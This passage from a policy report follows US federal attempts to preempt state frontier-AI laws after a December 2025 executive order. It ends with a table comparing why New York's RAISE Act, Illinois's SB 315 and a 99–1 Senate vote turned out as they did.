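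For the same reason, the vote is poor evidence of support for frontier AI bills. It left states free to pass them, along with every other kind of AI law.

### From the executive order to the 2026 drafts

Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defense bill in late 2025 and failed again. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with onerous AI laws. The department announced a task force for these lawsuits on January 9, 2026.

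An executive order can't repeal a state law, which only Congress or a court can override. The order's threats had little visible effect on the frontier AI bills. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and most Illinois Republicans voted for SB 315 the following spring. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said at the signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests".

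The order also called for a proposal for a federal law that would override state laws but leave those on child safety alone. It made no such exception for laws on catastrophic harm. The White House had apparently learned that the child safety argument had beaten the freeze, and it conceded that point.

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that imposed undue burdens. Blackburn released a draft bill that month, which combined a national standard with protections for children and creators. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was working on a bill in the House. In May, Trump floated a second executive order that would tell developers how to report powerful models to federal officials, according to Schweikert. That would have been a notable change for an administration that had resisted regulation, because reporting is a main requirement of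 the state laws.

Congress had not enacted any of these drafts by early December 2026, so no federal statute overrides the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Any bill still pending in January 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one, which Democrats will control.

### The three cases compared

| Possible cause | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | US Senate, 99–1 |
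|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Weak: many Republicans voted yes | Weak: most Republicans voted yes | Weak in the final vote, but a few Republicans were decisive |
| Lighter duties | Strong for Hochul's signature, weak for the legislature's vote | Moderate: light duties overall, but with audits | Not relevant |
| Developer support | Weak for the legislature's vote, possible for the signature | Strong, especially for keeping the audits | None: much of the industry wanted the freeze |
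| Laws in other states | None in June, strong by December | Strong: they made a third law cheap to support | Moderate: Tennessee's law gave Blackburn something to defend |
| New AI capabilities | Little evidence | Possible, but no member is known to have switched because of them | Little evidence |
| Child safety and artists' rights | Little evidence | Weak: negotiators left the child safety rules out | Strong |
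| States' authority | Little evidence | Moderate: sponsors stressed that Congress had not acted | Strong |
| An answer to the science-fiction charge | No known effect | No known effect; Didech's clearest reply came after the votes | No known effect |
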